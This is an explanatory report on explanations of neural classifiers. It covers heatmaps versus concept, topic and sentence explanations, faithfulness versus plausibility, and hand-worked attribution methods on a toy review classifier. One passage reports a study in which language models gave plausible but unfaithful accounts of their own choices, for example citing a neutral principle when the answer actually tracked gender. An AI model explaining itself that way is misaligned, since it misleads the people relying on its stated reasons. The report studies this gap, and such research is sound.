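# Heatmaps, concepts, topics and sentences as explanations of neural classifiers

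## Classifiers, decisions and what an explanation is meant to do

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph or a text, and gives a score to each of a fixed set of classes. The class with the highest score is the classifier's decision, for example that a photograph shows a wolf or that a review is favourable. Many classifiers are neural networks, which people train on labelled examples instead of programming with rules, so even the engineers who built one may not know why it made a particular decision. Explainable AI is the field that tries to explain these decisions.

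*Syntactic* explanations mark the parts of the input that drove a decision, usually with a heatmap, which is a coloured overlay on the pixels or words. *Semantic* explanations state a reason for the decision in concepts, topics or sentences. Researchers also use both terms in other senses. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao et al., 2025) draws much the same distinction between "localization" and "semantic" interpretability.

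### From input to decision

A neural network receives an image as the brightness values of its pixels, and a text as numbers that stand for its words. These numbers pass through a series of layers, each made up of small units called neurons. A typical neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight set during training, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear step, such as replacing a negative total with zero. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are called its activations, and they are the input to the next layer. The last layer produces the class scores.

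Wan and colleagues write the whole process as ŷ = g(f(x)), where f turns the image x into activations and g, the "head" of the classifier, turns those activations into the prediction ŷ. The activations are important for semantic explanations because a pattern of them may correspond to a property such as stripes, which a single pixel can't have. In *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023) treat the neuron as the smallest part of a network that can represent a concept, and add that a whole layer can represent one too.

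A class score may be a raw number (a logit) or a probability. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, allow either and keep the class fixed when the input changes. If deleting a word flips the decision, they still measure the change in the score of the originally predicted class.

A neural network's owner can inspect every weight. But one prediction can take millions of multiplications, as Molnar (2025) points out in *Methods Overview*, and no person can follow them from input to output.

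### A classifier small enough to check

Consider a classifier of restaurant reviews with a single score:

s = 3·tasty − 1·rude − 1·(waiter × rude)

Each word counts as 1 if it appears in the review and 0 otherwise, and a positive s means a favourable review. The product waiter × rude equals 1 only when both words occur, so "rude" lowers the score more in a review that also mentions a waiter. For "tasty burgers, rude waiter" the score is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, so the classifier's decision is favourable.

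This is a tiny neural network. A single neuron can compute the product by adding waiter and rude, subtracting 1, and replacing a negative result with zero. Its activation is 1 for the burger review and 0 for any review that lacks either word. One score is enough for two classes. If s is a logit, the standard conversion 1/(1 + e^(−s)) gives the burger review a probability of about 0.73 of being favourable.

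Only three words matter, so the classifier's entire behaviour fits in a table.

| Which of the three words occur | s | Favourable? |
|---|---|---|
| none, or "waiter" alone | 0 | no |
| "rude" | −1 | no |
| "rude" and "waiter" | −2 | no |
| "tasty", with or without "waiter" | 3 | yes |
| "tasty" and "rude" | 2 | yes |
| all three | 1 | yes |

The decision depends on "tasty" alone. The other two words change the score, but never enough to change the decision. So "why is this review favourable?" and "why is its score only 1?" have different answers, and explaining a score does not necessarily explain the decision.

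### One decision or general behaviour

A local explanation accounts for one decision, such as the verdict on the burger review. A global explanation describes how the classifier behaves in general. The table above is a complete global explanation, but nobody can tabulate every possible photograph, so global methods for real classifiers mostly describe average behaviour over a dataset. Averages can hide differences between inputs. For example, adding "rude" to a review lowers s by 1, or by 2 if the review also contains "waiter". If half of the reviews with "rude" also contain "waiter", the average drop is 1.5, which doesn't match the drop in any individual review.

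Wan and colleagues call an explanation "semi-local", between local and global, when it covers one class or a group of similar inputs. They place many concept methods in this category, whereas most heatmaps concern a single image. Local explanations can also be combined to show how a classifier behaves more generally. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, use SpRAy, which clusters the heatmaps of many inputs to reveal recurring decision strategies.

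Post hoc methods analyse a classifier after it has been trained, without changing it. The alternative is to build a classifier whose workings serve as the explanation, such as a short decision tree. A neural example is the concept bottleneck model, which first predicts concepts that people have chosen, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then computes the class from those predictions.

Wan and colleagues describe a trade-off between the two approaches. Post hoc explanations are generated separately from the prediction and may misrepresent it, while a built-in design restricts what the network can learn and may reduce accuracy. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, are warier of built-in explanations and treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs to be verified. Their example is attention, a mechanism by which a network weights the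 words of its input. Some researchers took those weights as an explanation, but later work cast doubt on that. The boundary between the two approaches isn't sharp either. Molnar observes that even logistic regression, a textbook example of an inherently interpretable model, needs further calculation after training before anyone can read its coefficients as odds ratios.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

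A heatmap of the burger review would show its four words, with "tasty" shaded in one colour because it raises the score and "rude" in another because it lowers it. "Burgers" would be left unshaded. The shading of "waiter", which matters only when "rude" is also present, would vary with the formula used to compute the heatmap. A topic explanation would group the words and show that "food" raised the score and "service" lowered it, with food having the larger effect. A sentence explanation might read: "Favourable, because the reviewer enjoyed the burgers despite the poor service."

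That sentence is wrong about the classifier, though most people would accept it. "Burgers" doesn't appear in the formula. The classifier responds to a word and doesn't measure enjoyment, so "tasty napkins, rude waiter" also scores 1, and "the burgers were not tasty" scores 3.

In the standard terms, which Jacovi and Goldberg set out, plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the classifier computed. The sentence about burgers is plausible but not very faithful. A system might produce such sentences if developers train its text generator on explanations that people wrote. The generator learns to write what people would write, and this training doesn't guarantee that its explanations match the classifier's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with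 a convincing but unfaithful reason for it. They suggest that this may be the worst case.

The same gap occurs in large language models that explain their own answers. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car kills four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. The model chose to continue, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When they swapped the genders, the model chose to swerve. Across 18 models, 5 to 15 percent of explanations were misleading enough that all five other models used as predictors wrongly guessed the model's answer to a similar question. On average, though, the explanations helped the predictors, closing 11 to 37 percent of the distance between their accuracy without explanations and perfect accuracy. An explanation simplifies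 the computation, so it always leaves something out. It can evidently be unfaithful in places and still informative, which fits Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness comes in degrees.

Conversely, "Favourable, because the word 'tasty' occurs" is faithful to the review classifier's decision but is a poor reason for judging a restaurant favourably. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) similarly notes that a wrong prediction can come with a faithful explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg want to keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness because people who rate an explanation are rating its plausibility. Finding a better test is hard, since Shanklin and colleagues show that existing measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

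### What people want explanations for

Developers often want to find spurious cues, which are features that predict the class in the training data but have nothing to do with what the class means. Delzer and Bender describe one classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture and another that detected pneumonia from hospital-specific markers on chest X-rays. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up unrelated signals. Ordinary testing tends to miss it because the test data usually contain the same cue as the training data.

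Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) show in *Why Should I Trust You?* that test accuracy can be badly misleading. They trained two classifiers to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, one on the original posts and one after removing many words that would not generalise. The first classifier was more accurate on the newsgroup test data (94.0 percent against 88.6) but less accurate on web pages about the same two subjects (57.3 percent against 69.0).

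In another experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. In its 20 training photographs, every wolf was against snow and no husky was, so the classifier learned to detect snow. The researchers showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw heatmap-style explanations of the same ten predictions, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The same people answered both times, so some of the shift may come from being asked again, but the jump from 12 to 25 is large. The explanations helped because they were implausible. The students could see that snow is a bad reason to call something a wolf.

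A classifier may not use a cue that is present in the data. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) makes this distinction and recommends changing the suspected cue while holding the medical content constant, to see whether the prediction changes.

Training a classifier until its heatmaps look right can improve the heatmaps much more than the classifier. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) tested this kind of training on pictures of clothing with planted cues, such as a coloured square in the corner. Training that pushed the heatmaps towards the garment raised their plausibility score by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6. Methods that changed the training pictures instead, for example by showing the garment alone, raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. Neither approach reliably made the explanations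 more faithful.

People who act on predictions need to know which ones to trust. In *Goals of Interpretability*, Molnar describes officials who receive a forecast of low water supply and must decide whether to issue drought plans. If the explanation conflicts with what they know about the region, they have grounds to question the forecast. This check only works if bad predictions tend to come with explanations that look wrong, but studies cited in *From Plausible to Actionable* found that language models' explanations often persuade people even when the prediction is wrong.

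Explanations can also help users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system whose heatmaps highlight random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would trust the nicer-looking heatmaps, even though none of the heatmaps would reflect what drove the classifier's decisions. In real systems, any tendency for explanations to look better when the classifier is right would have some of the same effect.

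For someone contesting a decision, faithfulness is partly a legal matter. Shanklin and colleagues note that US creditors who refuse a loan must send the applicant the principal reasons, and they argue that the law requires those reasons to reflect the real basis of the decision. In the leading European case, an Austrian operator refused a customer a phone contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer is entitled to a description of the "procedure and principles actually applied" in a form they can understand, and merely handing over an algorithm is not enough. A printout of every weight in a network would presumably fail that standard despite being perfectly faithful, as would a clear description of a different procedure. The court suggested that it could help to tell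 people how much different data would have changed the result. For the burger review, the explanation would say that the score would have been −2 without "tasty".

Finally, scientists sometimes hope to learn something new from a classifier. *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes one attempt by Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpreting neural networks. Its researchers studied a classifier that detects Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in blood. They broke its activations into features and found that the nine most responsible for its performance all tracked fragment length, which earlier work had not tied to the disease. They then trained a much simpler classifier on fragment length alone and tested it on 25 people from another study. It scored 0.78 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while one trained on methylation,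 the chemical marking of DNA that they had expected to matter most, scored 0.55. With so few people, the uncertainty is wide (0.56 to 0.95 for fragment length, 0.29 to 0.79 for methylation), so the comparison is only suggestive. Goodfire also concedes that fragment length might reflect either the disease or an artefact of how the data were collected. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of the classifier could not settle this, and the company says that establishing a biological mechanism will take laboratory experiments.

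## What "syntactic" and "semantic" mean when applied to explanations

A syntactic explanation identifies which parts of the input drove a decision, but not what about those parts mattered. The usual example is a heatmap, which colours each pixel or word by its attribution score, a number for how much it contributed to a class score under some stated rule. A semantic explanation gives the reason in concepts, topics or sentences. A concept is a property that people can name and recognise, such as "striped". A topic is a weighted group of words or features that tend to occur together, such as the vocabulary of restaurant service.

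Zhou, Sun and colleagues use "semantic explanations" in this sense in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*. They object that a heatmap doesn't show which concepts the network detected, so they split a class score into contributions from named concepts and draw a separate heatmap for each one. For a photograph classified as a topiary garden, "hedge" accounted for 21 percent of the score, "palm" for 8, "tail" for 7 and "sheep" for 5. "Tail" and "sheep" presumably contributed because the hedges were clipped into animal shapes. About 46 percent of the score was a residual that no named concept covered.

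Neither definition requires an explanation to be faithful. A heatmap, like the sentence about the burgers, can be wrong about the classifier.

### Other meanings of the two words

Logicians use the words differently. In logic, syntax concerns how symbols combine into well-formed sentences, and semantics concerns what the symbols stand for and which sentences are true. Barbiero, Fioravanti and colleagues (2023), in *Categorical Foundation of Explainable AI*, define explanations on this pattern. They begin with a vocabulary of symbols. A syntactic explanation is a set of sentences in that vocabulary, and a semantic explanation is a model of those sentences, which means an assignment of concrete values to the symbols. Their example of a syntactic explanation is the rule

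flies ∧ ¬animal → plane

or in English, "if it flies and is not an animal, it is a plane". The corresponding semantic explanation is the rule's truth function, which gives true or false for every combination of values.

Barbiero and colleagues treat heatmaps the same way. Let p₁, p₂ and so on name the pixels of an image, and let S mean "is salient". If the first two pixels are the salient ones, the syntactic explanation is the sentence S(p₁) ∧ S(p₂). The heatmap itself is a semantic explanation because it gives each pixel a concrete value, such as 0.9 or 0.1. They therefore class a logical rule as syntactic and Grad-CAM, a popular method that computes heatmaps from a late layer of the network, as semantic. This is the reverse of the definitions at the start of this section.

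LIME, the method behind the wolf and husky heatmaps, can also present its results as a bar chart with one bar per feature. In Barbiero and colleagues' formalism, the heatmap and the chart each have a vocabulary made up of a list of names and a single predicate, "is relevant". If the two lists are equally long, anyone can convert either display into the other without loss, so the two have the same expressive power. Barbiero and colleagues conclude that a user study comparing them measures how well people read each display, and doesn't show that one explanation contains more than the other. The condition about length matters in practice, since a heatmap over a million pixels has no equivalent chart with ten bars.

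Barbiero and colleagues prefer syntactic explanations, by which they mean logical rules or natural language rather than heatmaps. They think these convey reasons better than a picture tied to one image, which has limited scope. Most people who favour what this report calls semantic explanations would agree.

Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2020) had drawn the contrast three years earlier in *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence*. They also borrowed from logic, but used the terms differently. For them, a syntactic explanation describes the mechanism that produced a conclusion, and a semantic explanation concerns what the conclusion means. Suppose a system derives "Socrates is mortal" from "all men are mortal" and "Socrates is a man". The syntactic explanation is the chain of deduction, and the semantic explanation concerns what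 it means to be a man and to be mortal. If the system instead derived "Socrates is a duck", people could reject the conclusion because of its meaning, without inspecting the deduction. Heatmaps are syntactic in this sense, and Atakishiyev and colleagues observe that a heatmap ignores what an image depicts. But a complete printout of the network's calculations would also be syntactic, even though it isn't an explanation in terms of parts of the input.

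In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025), a "semantic heatmap" is a grid with concepts along both axes. Each cell records whether one concept outranks another for a given input, for example whether "metallic" outranks "ears" for a picture of a truck. Unlike a heatmap laid over an image, the grid does not show where anything is in the picture.

### No explanation without semantics

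Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that explanations in terms of raw pixels cannot work. They take their terminology from semiotics, the study of signs, where semantics is the relation between a sign and what it signifies. On their account, a neuron in a network means "whiskers" to the extent that its activation reliably tracks whiskers.

Their argument starts from counterfactual explanations, which describe a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. A bank might tell an applicant that an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 would have secured the loan. An adversarial example is also a slightly changed input, but one that makes a classifier go wrong. In a well-known case, faint noise that people can barely see turns a "panda" into a "gibbon". The argument runs as follows:

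1. Counterfactual explanations of decisions such as loan refusals make sense to ordinary people.
2. The same procedure produces counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples.
3. Adversarial examples don't make sense to ordinary people as explanations.
4. The procedure therefore can't account for the difference, and neither can the way it measures distance or the realism of the changed input.
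5. What remains is the meaning of the quantities that change. Income means something to the applicant, and the redness of one pixel doesn't.
6. So there can be no explanation without semantics.

The procedure in the second premise is an optimisation problem. Given a classifier f and an input x with predicted class y, find the input x′ that

minimises d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′, where y′ ≠ y

and d measures the distance between the two inputs. For the burger review, with distance measured as the number of words changed, the answer is the same review without "tasty". The mathematics is the same whether x lists words, incomes or pixels.

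Browne and Swift's fourth premise is a response to Sandra Wachter and her colleagues, who proposed counterfactual explanations and acknowledged that they resemble adversarial examples. Wachter and her colleagues suggested that adversarial methods use the wrong distance measure and so make tiny changes to many pixels, whereas a good explanation would change few things. Browne and Swift reply that researchers have fooled networks by changing a single pixel, and nobody finds the result explanatory. Wachter and her colleagues also suggested that adversarial images aren't realistic possibilities, but such images can still fool a classifier after someone prints them and photographs the printout.

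Browne and Swift conclude that, because networks usually work on raw data, deep learning researchers must either discover meanings in the hidden layers (those between input and output) or "concede defeat". If they found such meanings, they could explain, for example, that an image was labelled "building" because a neuron that responds to hubcaps had an activation of 0.32, and that at 0.87 the label would have been "car".

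Later work supports the second premise with qualifications. In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) identified conditions under which methods from the two fields are equivalent, and derived limits on how far apart their solutions can be. In *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Freiesleben (2020) denies that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are the same thing. He imagines a perfect image classifier. Someone can still produce a counterfactual for it by altering a handwritten 3 until it becomes a 9 and the classifier labels it as a 9, but there are no adversarial examples for it because those must be misclassified.

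That objection refutes the claim that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are identical, but Browne and Swift's argument only requires that the same procedure produces both. Freiesleben's account of why image searches go wrong is a stronger objection. Any training set covers very little of the space of possible images, so the nearest image across a decision boundary usually lies where the classifier had no training data and is unreliable. On this view, the baffling results come largely from classifier errors. With a perfect classifier, the same search over meaningless pixels would return a picture of a 9, and people would understand it.

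Freiesleben also points to real counterfactual images that appear to make sense. One pair of handwritten digits shows that a stroke at the lower left distinguishes a 6 from a 5 for the classifier. The viewer sees a stroke even though no pixel in the pair means "stroke". Similarly, the wolf and husky heatmaps led students to mention snow, although nothing in them was labelled "snow".

Browne and Swift are probably right that an explanation must mean something to the person who receives it. But that meaning doesn't have to come from inside the network. People can supply it themselves, though they may get it wrong.

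### Can neural networks be explained at all?

Walid Saba, writing for *Communications of the ACM*, accepts that there is no explanation without semantics. He adds two premises from Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's 1988 critique of neural networks. The first is that semantics requires invertible composition, meaning that one can recover the parts from the whole, as a reader can recover the words and grammar of a sentence. The second is that composition in neural networks is not invertible. Saba concludes that nobody can ever explain a neural network, and he recommends admitting this.

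Saba illustrates this with the hubcap neuron. If it has two inputs and outputs 0.87, infinitely many combinations of inputs and weights could have produced that output, so you can't tell from the output which one did. He lets the weights vary, although they are fixed after training. The point still holds with fixed weights, because if both are 1, the inputs could be 0.5 and 0.37, or 0.8 and 0.07.

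But a decision can be explained without working backwards from the output alone, because the person asking usually has the input and the network's owner can record every activation. Many different meals could come to £20, but an itemised receipt still explains the bill. The review classifier's composition isn't invertible either, since it gives "tasty" a score of 3 both with and without "waiter", but a six-row table explains it completely.

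The argument also changes the meaning of "semantics" between premises. Browne and Swift require only that a neuron reliably track something people recognise, and they contrast this with the discrete meanings of symbolic systems. Saba's second premise requires those discrete meanings. A neuron that fired only for hubcaps would meet Browne and Swift's criterion, no matter how many different input patterns activated it.

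His third premise is false for an important class of networks. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in standard text-generating language models, different input texts produce different activations at the last position with probability one, if the starting weights come from a continuous random distribution and training takes finitely many ordinary steps. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two texts with the same activations.

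Nikolaou and colleagues also recover the text from the activations. The activations at each position depend only on the words up to that point, so an algorithm can try every possible first word, keep the one that reproduces the recorded activations, and then move on to the second. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) used a slower search and recovered 97.5 percent of 200 short prompts exactly from the last layer of GPT-2, an early language model. The algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues recovered all 100 prompts in a separate set.

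The proof does not refute all of Saba's claim. It assumes smooth activation functions, whereas his example uses ReLU, which replaces negative totals with zero and is common in image classifiers. Recovering an input is also different from knowing what the activations mean. Someone who reconstructs the word "hubcap" from a list of numbers knows what the input was, but not what the network did with it.

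Whether neurons have recognisable meanings is an empirical question, and the evidence has changed considerably since 2020. Browne and Swift could then fairly describe neurons with clear meanings as exceptions. They cited a neuron in an image classifier that responded to cats and foxes but also to cars. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reported that a second network, trained to break activations into simpler components, could separate some such mixed neurons into parts that each have a single meaning.

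Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He helped produce the original evidence for mixed neurons and now thinks that he and others misread it. In the last layer of InceptionV1, the image classifier that much of the early work studied, almost no neurons were easy to interpret. When he improved the architecture but kept the size and training data the same, 99 to 100 percent were. The original architecture still gives messy late layers when he retrains it, which is some evidence that the improvement isn't due to better tools alone. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, by his colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026), similarly finds that neurons in language models can be described briefly and behave predictably.

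Other researchers translate activations into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The descriptions became more informative during training, even though the training rewarded only accurate rebuilding, not faithfulness itself. This method ought not to work if activations have no meaning that words can capture.

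There are reasons for caution. Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis, and his employer, Goodfire, sells interpretability research. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that many methods yield plausible explanations even of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which researchers using standard statistics found apparent signs of social emotions in a dead fish. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also stopped making a complete account of a network their main goal. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) describes Anthropic's shift towards work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar change at Google DeepMind. But both teams still partly interpret networks, which would be pointless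 if Saba were right. His conclusion looks untenable, while Browne and Swift's hope of finding meanings in hidden layers looks much more realistic than it did when they wrote.

### Four hard cases

A classifier labels a photograph "zebra", and the heatmap covers the animal's body. The classifier may have responded to the stripes or to the horse-like shape. A very fine heatmap might separate the two by colouring only the edges of the body, but a coarse one can't, because the stripes and the shape occupy the same region. A semantic explanation can at least identify which one it was. *Semantics for Global and Local Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) compares concepts, represented as directions in a network's activations, and finds that stripes matter more to "zebra" than other textures do. It doesn't compare stripes with the outline, so it doesn't settle the question here. A more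 direct test would be to remove the stripes from the photograph and keep the shape.

A heatmap of a text can't shade a missing word, even when the classifier's verdict depends on its absence. The restaurant classifier gives "rude waiter" a score of −2, so its verdict is unfavourable. A heatmap would shade "rude" and possibly "waiter", but without those words the score would be 0, which is still unfavourable. The verdict depends on the absence of "tasty". Images are slightly easier because an empty area still consists of pixels. A heatmap of a handwritten 5 could highlight the blank patch where a 6 would have a stroke, although viewers would have to work out that the patch was highlighted because it was blank.

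Sentences can easily express absence, as "not an animal" does in the rule about planes. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) describes a family of explanations of the form "this is a y because these features are present and those are absent". But not all semantic methods express absence. Zhou and colleagues allow only positive contributions from concepts, on the grounds that people find negated concepts harder to understand. Their explanations therefore can't include the lack of a bed as part of the reason a room was classified as a living room.

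Heatmaps for different classes often differ. In *Towards Self-Explainability of Deep Neural Networks with Heatmap Captioning and Large-Language Models* (2023), a photograph of a cat and a dog yields one heatmap over the cat for "tiger cat" and another over the dog for "bull mastiff". But suppose a photograph shows a single animal that might be a wolf or a husky, and both heatmaps cover its face. They show that the face counts towards both classes, but not why one class won. Concepts could help explain this if they differed, for instance if eye colour favoured "wolf" and facial markings favoured "husky". If both explanations listed "fur" and "pointed ears", they would not explain the result either. Zhou and colleagues show several classes of scene that share the concept "cliff" but with different weights. In such cases, a list of concepts without their weights omits what separates the classes.

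A heatmap that shades "tasty" is still syntactic by the definition, even though it seems to give a reason as well as a location, because it marks the word without showing what about it mattered. The classifier might respond to praise for food, to praise in general or to the string of letters, and the heatmap would look the same in each case. Most readers will assume the first, but the review classifier responds to the letters. The heatmap also can't show that "rude" counts for more when "waiter" is present. Still, a reader learns much more from one shaded word than from one shaded pixel. Browne and Swift list individual characters, along with pixels, as raw data with little meaning, so on their account a heatmap over letters would be much less informative than one over words.

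### A difference of kind or of degree

Semantic explanations differ in kind from syntactic ones in their form. Barbiero and colleagues recommend comparing explanations by their vocabularies, which shows why, although they use the two labels the other way round. A heatmap's vocabulary has names for the input parts and one predicate, "is salient". It has no symbols for "is striped" or "is missing", so a heatmap can't express them, however precise its scores or numerous its pixels. A semantic explanation has at least one predicate for a property of the thing depicted or described.

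How much a person learns from an explanation depends heavily on the parts of the input it refers to. A pixel means almost nothing alone, a patch of snow means something, a word means more, and "annual income" on a loan application may be clear by itself. An attribution score for income is syntactic in form, but it can be as informative as a sentence. Like a sentence, it can also mislead if the classifier is using income as a stand-in for something else, such as age.

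Semantic explanations also differ in degree. "Striped" is fairly precise, but a topic named "service" may contain words that have little to do with service. The name "hubcap" fits a neuron less well if 95 percent of its responses are to hubcaps than if all of them are. Browne and Swift hold that meaning depends on how reliably an activation tracks a concept, so on their account there is no exact point at which the name becomes correct.

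## How heatmaps are computed

Different rules for computing a heatmap's attribution scores often give different scores for the same decision, usually because they measure different things. The review classifier is small enough to show this by hand. Its formula is s = 3·tasty − rude − waiter × rude, so "tasty burgers, rude waiter" scores 1. Most of the calculations below leave out "burgers" because it gets 0 under nearly every rule.

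### Gradient times input

The gradient of a class score is a list of slopes, one for each number in the input. Each slope is the rate at which the score would change if that number rose slightly and the others stayed the same. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) made a heatmap by colouring each pixel by the size of its slope. The brightest pixels are those where a small change would affect the score most. The method is fast because a single backward pass through the network yields every slope.

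A steep slope doesn't mean that an input contributed much to the score. In a linear formula, an input contributes its weight times its value, and gradient times input extends this to networks:

φᵢ = xᵢ × ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

Here f is the class score, xᵢ is one input number and φᵢ is its attribution score. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes φᵢ as an estimate of how the class score would change if xᵢ were zero. The rule therefore estimates how much the class score depends on one part of the input, given everything else in the input.

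For the burger review, the slope is 3 for "tasty", −1 − waiter = −2 for "rude", and −rude = −1 for "waiter". Every word has the value 1, so these slopes are also the attribution scores. They sum to 0, although the review's score is 1.

Each number correctly measures the effect of deleting one word. Deleting "rude" alone raises the score by 2, from 1 to 3, and deleting "waiter" alone raises it by 1. But either deletion removes the classifier's extra penalty for the pair, so the rule counts that penalty twice.

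The estimates are exact here only because s changes linearly as any one word goes from 1 to 0. A network's output often curves or flattens out. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-input network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so gradient times input gives x no credit, even though setting x to 0 would lower the output to 0.

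### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues solve this problem by comparing the input x with a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of any signal. Their method, integrated gradients, averages each slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies it by the distance travelled:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The variable α is the fraction of the path covered so far. In the one-input network, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. Multiplying the average slope of 0.5 by the distance of 2 gives x the full credit of 1.

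For the burger review, the baseline is the empty review. At a fraction α of the way along the path, every word has the value α, and the slopes are 3 for "tasty", −1 − α for "rude" and −α for "waiter". The average of α between 0 and 1 is one half, so the attribution scores are 3, −1.5 and −0.5, which sum to 1.

The attributions from integrated gradients always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Over a very short stretch of the path, the score changes by the sum of each part's slope times its movement, and adding up the stretches gives the whole change. Integrated gradients therefore measure how much of the change from the baseline's score comes from each part when all the parts grow together.

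In practice, a computer averages the slopes at a finite number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to come within 5 percent of the exact result, and they advise users to check the sum of the scores. With 20 evenly spaced points, including the end of the path but not the start, the scores for the burger review sum to 0.95. With one point, the rule reduces to gradient times input.

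### Shapley values

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a formula for dividing a group's winnings among its members. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) used it to unify several existing explanation methods under the name SHAP. The parts of the input are the members, and the class score is the winnings. The calculation starts with all the parts absent and adds them one at a time, which changes the score at each step. A part's Shapley value is the change from adding it, averaged over every possible order.

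| Order of adding the words | tasty | rude | waiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| tasty, rude, waiter | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| tasty, waiter, rude | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| rude, tasty, waiter | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| rude, waiter, tasty | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| waiter, tasty, rude | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| waiter, rude, tasty | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| Average | 3 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

Whichever of "rude" and "waiter" comes second gets the whole penalty for the pair. Each word comes second in half of the orders, so the average scores match those from integrated gradients.

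The usual formula groups together the orders in which the same set of parts, S, comes before part i:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The formula gives the average amount that part i adds to the class score when the parts are added in random order. Here d is the number of parts, |S| is the number of parts in S, and v(S) is the class score when only the parts in S are present. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the parts in S come before i in a random order.

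Exact Shapley values for d words require a score for each of the 2ᵈ subsets, which is 8 for three words but over a million for 20. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call exact calculation generally infeasible beyond 20 words, so software scores only a sample of the subsets. KernelSHAP, a popular method, scores random subsets and fits a linear formula to the results, much as LIME does. LIME weights the subsets by a rule of thumb, while KernelSHAP uses weights that Lundberg and Lee derived to make the coefficients equal the Shapley values when the fit includes every subset.

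### Additivity and the shared penalty

An explanation is additive if the parts' scores, plus a starting value, sum to the class score. Lundberg and Lee write this as a small model of its own:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_d z_d

Each z is 1 if a part is present and 0 if it is absent, and φ₀ is the score with every part absent. For the burger review, g = 3·tasty − 1.5·rude − 0.5·waiter. This matches the classifier's score for the full review and the empty one, but not for every partial review. Without "rude", g is 2.5 while the classifier gives 3. An additive formula has no term for waiter × rude, so it divides that penalty between the two words.

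Shapley's argument for an equal division rests on four conditions. The scores must sum to the total, parts with interchangeable effects must get equal scores, parts with no effect must get zero, and the scores for a sum of formulas must be the sums of the scores for each formula. The last condition lets us score the classifier's three terms separately. "Tasty" gets all of the first term, 3, and "rude" gets all of the second, −1. In the third, "tasty" has no effect and the other two words are interchangeable, so those two get −0.5 each. No other division meets all four conditions.

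This is a reasonable convention, but nothing inside the classifier corresponds to half a penalty. The conditions also don't single out one method. Sundararajan and colleagues have their own proof that integrated gradients is the only single-path method that always treats interchangeable inputs alike.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can give different results. Suppose a classifier's score is the smaller of two numbers, which are both 0 in the baseline and are 1 and 3 in the input. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first number because it is the smaller one along the whole path from baseline to input. Shapley values give each number half the credit because neither raises the score without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective.

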